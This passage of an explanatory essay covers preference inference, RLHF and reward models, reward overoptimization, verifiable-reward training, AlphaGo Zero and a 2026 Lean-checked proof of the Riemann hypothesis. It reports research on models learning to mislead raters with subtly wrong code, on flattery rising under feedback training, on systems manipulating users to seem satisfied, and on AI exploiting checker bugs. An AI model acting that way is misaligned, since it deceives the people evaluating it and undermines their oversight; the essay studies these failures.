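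But the system has to assume that the discounting is a mistake. Nadia would behave the same way if she valued restraint in shops and crisps at home. Learning a person's errors from scratch is also difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising attempt in which the model of the planner starts out nearly rational and then adapts to fit a person who makes systematic errors. A few years later, Ziebart and colleagues judged that learning such errors automatically is often difficult even under unrealistic assumptions.

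The obvious alternative is to ask people. Nadia has said that she wants to stop eating crisps, and a system could give her words more weight than her behaviour. This assumes that she is sincere and knows what she wants, which is often but not always reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook their own biases. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, a definition that already favours Nadia's resolutions over her eating. Whether such idealised choices should count for more than actual ones is a question about norms.

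Using several sources of evidence makes a system less dependent on any one assumption. What Nadia says, what she buys when she isn't hungry and how she feels the next morning can each mislead, but probably not all in the same way. A system could also look at how a decision came about. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may have worked out the odds from her cards and want to win the money. Or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. The steps that led to the call differ in the two cases, but they would reveal her aim only if the observer knew what each one meant, and nobody can yet read a human brain that way.

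If uncertainty remains, the system can hedge. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) developed a method that takes account of many reward functions that fit the demonstrations, without trying to identify the right one. A pantry that can't determine whether Nadia loves crisps or regrets them might keep ordering the few small bags she used to buy, which is tolerable either way. Hedging works only if something has already narrowed the possibilities, because no order is safe if the system also has to consider that she wants the opposite of everything she does.

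A more recent proposal returns the task of separating aims from errors to the person. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (2025), Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues start from the facts that people make mistakes even in very important decisions and that they want different things. Leaving people alone does nothing about their mistakes, while nudging everyone towards the same choice assumes that the choice is good for everyone. Ludwig and colleagues propose that algorithms act as "thought partners" that help people reach judgements they would stand by after reflection. Such a partner might ask Nadia whether she wants to keep the crisps on the shopping list, and then do as she says. But a conversation can change her wishes as well as clarify them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that tries to maximise a person's inferred reward may gain by making the person easier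 to satisfy. A thought partner trained on how satisfied Nadia seems would therefore have an incentive to talk her into liking crisps.

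## Training on human judgements instead of human actions

People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either. A system can therefore produce several answers and learn from which ones people choose. This avoids much of the difficulty of inferring what people want from how they behave, because by choosing, people directly indicate which result they think is better. The method still assumes that they choose the better result.

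The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from an imitator, a model trained on demonstrations. Raters compare the imitator's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Further training then adjusts the imitator to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

### From choices to scores

A reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score r(x, y). It assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

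1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))).

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning makes the same assumption about people's choices. Under this assumption, an answer that scores 3 points higher than another wins 95% of the time. The network trains on the raters' choices with the loss that T-REX uses for ranked demonstrations. To collect pairs quickly, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked raters to rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

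Only differences between the reward model's scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. A positive score then means that the reward model rates a summary above the average human-written one. A policy can keep improving its score past zero, whereas behaviour cloning gives the lowest loss to a model that reproduces the human writers exactly.

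The reward model still imitates people, but it imitates their judgements instead of their actions. Like Goldberg's models of clinicians, it can average out inconsistency in those judgements. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters agreed 77% of the time. As with any pooled decisions, errors that most raters share will remain.

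### From scores to a policy

A reward model learns from a limited range of answers, and its scores may be meaningless for very different ones. Training therefore rewards high scores but charges the policy for moving away from the imitator. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the imitator and π is the new policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one concentrates on answers that the imitator rarely gives. The number β sets the price of this divergence.

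The best policy under this objective is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Substituting this formula into the objective turns it into β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π*. Real training only approximates this policy. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

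Suppose the imitator answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and the correct answer scores 3 points more than each of the others. At β = 1, its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × e³ = 2.01, while the other answers keep a combined weight of 0.9. The correct answer's new probability is 2.01/2.91, or 69%. At β = 0.5, it is 98%. Now suppose the imitator also gives a particular false answer 10% of the time, and raters like it as much as the correct one.

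| | Imitator | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, with no rival | 10% | 69% | 98% |
| Correct answer, with an equally popular falsehood | 10% | 42% | 49.5% |
| The falsehood | 10% | 42% | 49.5% |

The falsehood becomes more common by exactly as much as the truth, and no value of β will separate them.

Judgements can help where low-temperature sampling fails. In an earlier example, 45% of people chose the same tempting mistake and 40% chose the right move, so a system that always took the most common choice was always wrong. If raters who see the moves side by side score the right one 3 points higher than every other move, training at β = 1 raises its probability from 40% to 93%. This works only if raters recognise the right move when they see it, including many who would not have played it themselves.

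The formula also shows how much the method depends on the imitator. An answer that the imitator has no chance of giving keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. One that the imitator gives once in a million attempts must score about 14β higher than all the others to reach a probability of one half.

### Did the writers and the raters want the same thing?

Stiennon and colleagues trained their models on Reddit posts, where authors often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Raters compared the models' summaries with the authors' own. A model with 13 billion parameters, trained to imitate the authors' summaries, won 43% of its comparisons. A model a tenth of that size, trained on human feedback, won 61%. The largest feedback-trained model won about 70%, or about 65% after correcting for its longer summaries.

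All these models wrote at a temperature of zero, so the imitation model already had any benefit of removing random variation. It still did worse than the people it imitated, and the feedback accounts for the difference between the models.

It is less clear that the feedback-trained models were better at what the Reddit authors had been trying to do. Cunningham points out that the raters had explicit criteria, which the authors apparently had no incentive to meet. The raters judged mainly how well a summary would inform someone who had not read the post, whereas an author may have wanted to be funny, or to repeat a question for people who had just read it.

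A side result in the same paper shows how much such a mismatch can matter. On a set of news articles, raters gave the human-written reference summaries an average of 5.54 out of 7, and gave the first three sentences of each article, copied unchanged, an average of 6.23. Length explained much of the difference, but the copied sentences still scored slightly higher after a correction for it. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which raters had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them the reference summary left out a key point, often because its writer expected readers to have seen the headline. In 10 it included information that was not in the article. The copied sentences scored higher mainly because the professional news site that wrote the reference summaries had written them for a different purpose.

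InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, comes closer to a fair comparison. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who both wrote demonstrations and ranked the models' answers. In the best-known result, raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That result is probably due more to GPT-3, which had learned to continue web pages and often did not follow instructions. A more relevant comparison is with a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the contractors' demonstrations. Raters preferred InstructGPT to this model 73% of the time, and because the same team supplied both kinds of data, a difference in taste between writers and raters is a less likely explanation. But this model imitated the contractors, so the result does not show that InstructGPT wrote better answers than the contractors themselves did.

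The researchers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but in the final evaluation they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The contractors also had to guess what users meant by their prompts.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, compared a system with its demonstrators, and gave demonstrators and raters very similar instructions. The demonstrators used a text-based browser to research questions and write answers with references. One model was trained on about 6,000 of these demonstrations, and a reward model was trained on about 16,000 comparisons. For each question, the final system wrote 64 answers and submitted the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to those of the model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time.

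Nakano and colleagues conclude that human feedback was essential because they would not expect imitation alone to pass 50%, though they allow that it might by being less noisy than the demonstrators. The margin over people is small, and the comparison was uneven in one respect, since the system made 64 attempts and each demonstrator made one. The result still shows what judgements can add, because making 64 attempts only helps if something can tell which is best, and the reward model had learned to do this from people.

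The system was preferred to the demonstrators but was still not reliable. On TruthfulQA, the test built around popular misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, compared with 94% for people in the original study.

### Why judging can be easier than doing

Cunningham attributes the advantage of training on evaluations to tacit knowledge, which people can draw on when they judge something but not always when they have to produce it. Similarly, people are much better at recognising a word they saw earlier than at recalling it. Someone may see at once that a paragraph is clumsy without knowing how to improve it. If that person rates thousands of paragraphs, a reward model can learn to predict the ratings, and a policy can then search for paragraphs with high predicted ratings.

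Some tasks are inherently easier to check than to do. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two by looking for repeated numbers, but completing one takes much longer. Computer scientists generally believe that many problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

Judging work can be as hard as producing it. A rater checking a medical claim may need to do as much research as the writer. Nakano and colleagues made their system collect references partly to spare raters this work. Judging may also be no easier when the quality of the work becomes clear only later, as with business plans, or when faults are easy to hide, as in a long computer program.

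The reward model learns everything from the comparisons, so a policy trained on its scores cannot receive more information than the comparisons contain. Engineers can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs, making each preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The most common such method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions, which include perfect optimisation and a policy and reward model that can express the same set of reward functions. This is because the formula for π* can also be solved for the reward, so every policy corresponds to a reward function.

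In practice the longer route won. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same comparisons, the same starting model and the same optimiser for both routes. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst. Its win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the amount of data. (GPT-4o, another language model, did the judging in place of people.)

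Their explanation is that a rule for scoring summaries is simpler than a rule for writing them, so a network can learn it from fewer examples. They give the example of a maze, where checking that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than knowing the right turn at every junction. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

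The explanation also predicts when the advantage should disappear, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First they asked for two-word summaries, which leave little to plan, and the extra stage raised the win rate by about one point at most. Then they scored ordinary summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human reference summary reappears in the same order. To predict this score, a model must have learned the reference summary, in which case it could generate that summary directly. The reward model gave no improvement on this test.

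These tests fit the explanation well, but both also changed the task in other ways, and two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. Swamy and colleagues studied a gap in the learner. Even if people were no better at judging summaries than at writing them, a network might still learn more from their judgements, because the rule behind the judgements is simpler.

### Operators who could not do the task

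Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, studied tasks that people can hardly demonstrate. Operators controlled a two-armed robot through a virtual-reality headset. They had to move a plate of eight small tomatoes without spilling any, pass a marker from one gripper to the other and stand it upright, and pour wine into a glass. Skilled operators nearly always failed, but according to the paper they could immediately say what had gone wrong, such as the plate tilting too far.

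The researchers' system, GLIDE, turns such knowledge into "guardrails", short programs that alter an operator's commands before they reach the robot. One guardrail keeps the two grippers within 0.8 centimetres of the same height while they carry the plate. Another holds the gripper still for about half a second as it releases the marker. With the guardrails, operators could finally produce successful demonstrations, and a robot policy learned from both these and the failed attempts. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

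| Task | Operators alone | Operators with experts' guardrails | Operators with GLIDE's guardrails | Trained robot with GLIDE's guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the tomatoes | 0% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Standing the marker up | 10% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Pouring the wine | 0% | 60% | 90% | 60% |

The trained robot far outperformed the unaided operators. It had learned from the same operators' attempts with guardrails, and it did not clearly outperform those attempts. The robot also used the guardrails, and without them its success rates fell to 0%, 40% and 40%.

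The study is weaker evidence about human judgement than its premise suggests, because an AI coding agent wrote GLIDE's guardrails. The agent worked from a description of the task and the robot's control code, then revised the guardrails after studying recordings of the attempts. Operators could add comments but did not have to explain failures. The results for guardrails that human experts wrote by hand are a better test of what people know. These guardrails raised the operators' combined successes from 1 in 30 to 14 in 30, so people knew something useful about tasks that operators could barely perform. GLIDE's guardrails raised the total to 25 in 30, although this figure is slightly inflated because the researchers reported the best of three rounds for each task.

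The agent needed the recordings too. Its first two sets of guardrails for pouring wine produced no successes in 20 attempts, and the third produced nine in ten.

### Optimising a reward model too far

A reward model only approximates the raters' judgements, so a policy trained hard enough against it will find answers that it scores too highly. Stiennon and colleagues saw this in 2020. As they trained policies harder against an early reward model, raters at first liked the summaries more, then less. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. Even the final reward model was biased towards long summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

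Measuring this effect precisely would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked how the gold score changed.

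One way to optimise is to sample *n* answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (a − b·d),

where *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a logarithm in place of the second *d*.

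Random noise in the proxy does not fully explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. Then an answer that leads by 4 points on the proxy will lead by 2 points on the true score on average, so a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. For the true score to fall, the proxy must have some other kind of error, such as scoring unusual answers far too highly.

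Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. In these experiments, penalising the model for moving away from the imitator worked much like stopping the training early, and the gold score at any given distance from the imitator was the same with or without the penalty.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. In their simplified model, the true qualities of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The gain over the original policy is then at most

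σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

- K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend.
- M is the number of comparisons.
- p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The second limit exists because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant. The policy has no information about the rest, so it can at best pick the best of those 2*pM*. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. A thousand relevant comparisons (*pM* = 1,000) allow a gain of up to 3.9σ, and a million allow up to 5.4σ, so a thousand times the data raises the limit by only 38%.

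The independence assumption is a strong one, since real reward models can use what they learn about one answer to judge another. Even so, a law of this form closely fitted the results when Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The law implies that the distance developers let a policy move from the imitator should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so collecting more comparisons is a slow way to make further optimisation safe.

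### When the raters are wrong

The experiments with gold models treat the gold model as correct by definition. They measure how far a reward model departs from its raters' judgements, but those judgements may themselves be wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined this second gap. The researchers had people evaluate models' answers before and after RLHF, then compared those evaluations with known correct answers. After RLHF, the models' answers were more convincing but no more correct. On programming tasks, the models learned to write partly wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators had designed. These programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for. The training followed standard practice and was not intended to make the models deceptive. The paper concludes that success at detecting models built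 to mislead is not a good benchmark for detecting models that learn to mislead unintentionally.

The formula for π* shows how ordinary training can make errors harder to find. Suppose 50% of an imitator's programs are correct, 30% have a noticeable bug and 20% have a hidden bug that raters miss. Raters score programs with noticeable bugs 3 points lower and cannot tell the other two groups apart. After training at β = 1, 70% of the programs are correct, 28% have a hidden bug and 2% have a noticeable one. The programs are better overall, but the share of faulty programs with hidden bugs has risen from 40% to 93%. Raters now notice bugs in only 2% of programs, so they will overestimate how much the model has improved. In the 2024 result, correctness did not improve. One possible cause is that some wrong programs look better to raters than correct ones.

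Flattery can arise in the same way. Suppose users choose a flattering answer over an honest one 62% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.5, and the imitator gives the two equally often. Training at β = 0.5 makes the flattering answer 2.7 times as common as the honest one. At β = 0.1 it is about 150 times as common, so the system almost always flatters even though users only mildly prefer it.

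InstructGPT's contractors judged answers to other people's questions, so they had less reason to enjoy praise in those answers than a user who rates a chatbot's opinion of their own poem. On reflection, that user might say they want accuracy over flattery, as *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* proposes, but a reward model trained on their immediate ratings learns what they preferred when they gave them.

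Adding raters removes such errors only if the new raters do not share them. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose choices were not used in training. The models predicted these choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they had learned from. This is good evidence that InstructGPT had not simply adapted to a few people's tastes, but we would also expect this result if both groups had the same weaknesses.

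### What people can judge

For any two answers to the same question, the formula gives

π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

If raters cannot tell whether A or B is better, the two answers get equal scores, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as after imitation training. So on questions that people cannot judge, training on their judgements does not improve on imitation. If people consistently prefer the wrong answer, the system becomes worse than an imitator.

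The limit on such a system is therefore the best answer that people can recognise, among those the imitator has a realistic chance of producing. This can be well above what most people would write if the task is to summarise a short post, but it may be no higher than before if the answer is a claim that no rater can check. The formula assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' verdicts exactly, but a strong model trained by weaker supervisors may sometimes generalise better than an exact copy of their verdicts would.

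Developers can raise the limit that human judgement places on a system by making its answers easier to judge. WebGPT did this by quoting web pages to support its answers, and Stiennon and colleagues suggest training AI systems to help people evaluate work they could not assess alone. Such help has limits. For example, a rater can confirm that a quoted page supports an answer without knowing whether the page is right, so training on that rater's choices does not teach the system to prefer accurate pages over ones that merely look trustworthy.

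## Games and mathematics, where success can be checked exactly

The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can learn from the results of its games without anyone judging its moves. The same applies in mathematics when a computer can check an answer or a proof. A system trained on such results can earn a reward for a move or an argument that no human rater would have approved, but not for one that is merely convincing.

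### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. DeepMind first trained a network to imitate human players, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server, and the network learned to predict the human player's move correctly 57% of the time. Versions of the network then played one another, and training made the winners' moves more probable. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only to imitate. Another network learned from self-play games to estimate who was winning, and in matches AlphaGo combined such networks with a search through possible continuations.

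AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), used no human games. Its network started with random weights and learned only from games against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

To find out how much human games would have helped, the researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict human players' moves. They compared the two networks on records of professional games.

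| | Trained on human moves | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Squared error in predicting the winner (0 is perfect) | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play network was better at predicting which of them would win, and it was a much stronger player. The human-trained player was ahead at first, but the self-play player overtook it within 24 hours of training and, after 36 hours, passed the version that had beaten Lee. The human-trained player was therefore weaker than that version, which the self-play player went on to beat in 100 games out of 100.

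AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, far more than the human records contained, so the amount of data may explain part of the gap between the two networks. But more records of the same people's games would mainly have made the network trained on human records better at predicting their moves.

### The loop of search and self-play

For each position *s*, AlphaGo Zero's network gives a probability p(a) for every move *a* and a value *v* between −1 and 1 that estimates the final result. Training repeats the following steps.

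1. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 continuations. At each point it follows the move with the highest value of Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)). Here Q(a) is the average value found after move *a* so far, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries and *c* is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network considers likely but the search has hardly tried.
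2. The search produces new probabilities π(a), based on how often it tried each move, and the program uses these to choose its move.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a), plus a small penalty on large weights.
5. If the new network wins at least 55% of its games against the current best one, it takes over the production of games.

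Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.6 and another 0.1. The search finds that the first move loses a group of stones, so it tries that move only 320 times out of 1,600 and the second 1,120 times. Those shares, 0.2 and 0.7, become the training targets for the two moves. Next time, the network will suggest the second move sooner, and the search can look further ahead.

The second part of the loss in step 4 is the loss used in behaviour cloning, so AlphaGo Zero is also an imitator, but it imitates its own network assisted by search. The ceiling in Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1 applies within each round, since a network that copies the search perfectly plays no better than the search. The search then improves in the next round because it uses the improved network. Search raised the rating of a bigger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, from 3,055 to 5,185. By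 the usual rating formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

A loop like this could also reinforce its own errors, because a wrong estimate of *v* misleads the search. The actual game results limit these errors. If the program overrates a kind of position, it loses games from such positions, and the first term of the loss function then lowers the estimate.

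*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its program, AlphaZero, was given only the rules of each game. It won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against the chess engine Stockfish. AlphaZero is far stronger than chess models that only imitate people.

### Training language models on checkable answers

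A language model with random weights would almost never write a correct solution to a mathematical problem, so it would have nothing to learn from. Developers therefore start with a model trained on human text, called the base model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely.

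The formula for the best policy under human feedback also applies here, if a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and β again sets the penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). At β = 0.2, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time would solve it 89% of the time after training. Training no longer favours popular falsehoods, because the checker scores them 0 however many people would believe them. But a model that solves a problem one time in a million would still succeed only about one time in 6,700.

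In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues examined whether RLVR gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

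Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it has a 90% chance of solving each problem in 70% of the test and never solves the rest.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| After RLVR | 63% | 70% | 70% |

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, using several families of models and problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when allowed many attempts. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models found. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

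One objection is that pass@k overstates the base model's ability, because a model that makes hundreds of attempts may guess the correct numerical answer without a valid argument. This is less of a problem in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass a set of tests.

Other researchers argue that the result depends on how the training is done. Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 that longer training on more varied tasks let a model solve problems that its base model failed however many times it tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) supports this view, and its title is a direct reply to Yue and colleagues. A curriculum presents easier problems before harder ones, which could matter when solutions have many steps. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will complete a ten-step solution about once in ten billion attempts. If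 practice on short problems raises that to 90% per step, the model will complete all ten steps about 35% of the time. The formula above leaves out this effect because it treats every problem separately, whereas training a network on one problem also changes how it answers others.

The example also shows that the two sides disagree partly about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so in a trivial sense the base model already contains every proof. In practice, if the base model would need ten billion attempts to find a solution and the trained model finds it one time in three, the trained model has a new ability.

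Go shows that learning from results can add abilities that more sampling could not provide in practice. Nobody could have got championship play from AlphaGo Zero's initial random network by sampling from it more often. In self-play, the opponent was always about as strong as the learner, which automatically created a curriculum. Yue and colleagues give good evidence that the training they examined mostly made models more reliable, but their results do not establish a limit on what longer or better-ordered training can do.

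### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers about as evenly as if chance had placed them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

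In a letter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge recalls planning to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guiding the work to the right counterpart of that setting. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example concerns an older argument by Stepanov, which proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for different mathematical objects. The argument relies on a property called multiplicity, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The collaborators considered imitating multiplicity with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over the numbers up to X.

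Other people contributed indirectly. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) writes that at first look the proof seems to use the full power of the modern Langlands program, a large body of theory connecting number theory with other fields. Mathematicians built that theory, and others wrote Lean, its library and the formal statement of the hypothesis. The neuroscientist Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. If that holds, the proof is an extreme case of combining what different people knew, which *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* calls skill generalization.

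Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, thinks Claude could not have found the proof without Alpöge, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says the result seems to have required his expertise. Anthropic reported that in August Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked, though it produced a lesser result along the way. This is only weak evidence that Claude needed Alpöge, because he may have used a stronger model in the autumn. Human guidance is not always necessary. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to the Quanta report summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

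One of Silver and Sutton's arguments for learning from experience is that human data do not contain theorems nobody has yet proved. The proof weakens this argument, because a system that started from human text helped to prove such a theorem. But the proof does not settle the dispute about RLVR, because it came from months of guided work by a finished model. Settling that dispute would require comparing the model with its base version over a very large number of attempts.

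### Why these standards are safe to optimise

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy trained too hard against it ends up with high scores and worse answers. The rules of Go, by contrast, define winning, so a program that wins more games is a better player in the sense its designers intended, whatever its moves look like.

Even with exact scoring, a program learns only from the games it plays. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a later program that also learned by self-play, and the opponent won more than 97% of its games. Strong human players could easily have beaten its strategy, but KataGo had rarely met anything like it. All these games were scored correctly, so the weakness came from what KataGo had practised.

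Proof checking has more places where something can go wrong. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recommended asking about any AI-generated Lean proof, eight days before Alpöge's release:

- Does the formal statement mean what the theorem means?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that exact statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Only people can judge whether the formal statement is the intended one, since a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. For the Riemann hypothesis this was fairly easy, because experts had vetted the formal statement before the proof existed. Bugs in the checker matter more as AI systems improve. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that past bugs have allowed proofs of 0 = 1. He expects that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws, though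 he saw no sign of it in this case.

The Lean and Mathlib communities ran several checkers written independently in different programming languages, so an error would have to get past all of them. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no unproved assumption added.

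A correct final answer is a weaker standard than a checked proof. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) that checks only the number rewards that reasoning too. Checking a proof in Lean verifies only the formal proof, and the written proof it accompanies may be different. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, did not correspond to the written proof.

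### What the checks leave out

The checker accepted Alpöge's 17-million-line proof, and five days later it accepted a version of about 76,000 lines by Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude. Alpöge's is more than 200 times as long, but both count equally as proofs, so he had little reason to be brief. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted making the proof long on purpose. He also admitted that he had been joking when he said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages; the real figure was about 60,000.

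People are still working out how the proof runs. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other statements and proves none of them outright. Holtz's shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) also leaves one essential bound unproved.

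How much this matters depends on what mathematics is for. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a widespread view among mathematicians that proofs have always been a proxy for human understanding, because people could rarely prove a hard theorem without understanding something new. On this view, Lean can check almost perfectly whether a proof is correct, but a correct proof is no longer a measure of human understanding. Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as for new proofs.

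Whether a program wins at Go does not measure how human its play is. AlphaGo Zero chose the same moves as professionals less often than the network trained on human games did, which is not a fault in a program meant to win. But someone who wanted a practice partner that plays like a person would have to choose the human-trained network, even though it is weaker.

Neither kind of check determines which problems are worth the effort. Lean accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as it would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some problems are valuable mainly for the methods people invent while trying to solve them. Tao (2026) gave the example of the Navier–Stokes problem, since engineers already simulate fluids well without a solution to it. He warned that a mostly AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Hexagon, a new server for mathematical papers,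 requires contributors to disclose how much of a paper an AI wrote and how much of the paper they understand.

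## Courts and medicine, where recorded outcomes are only part of the goal

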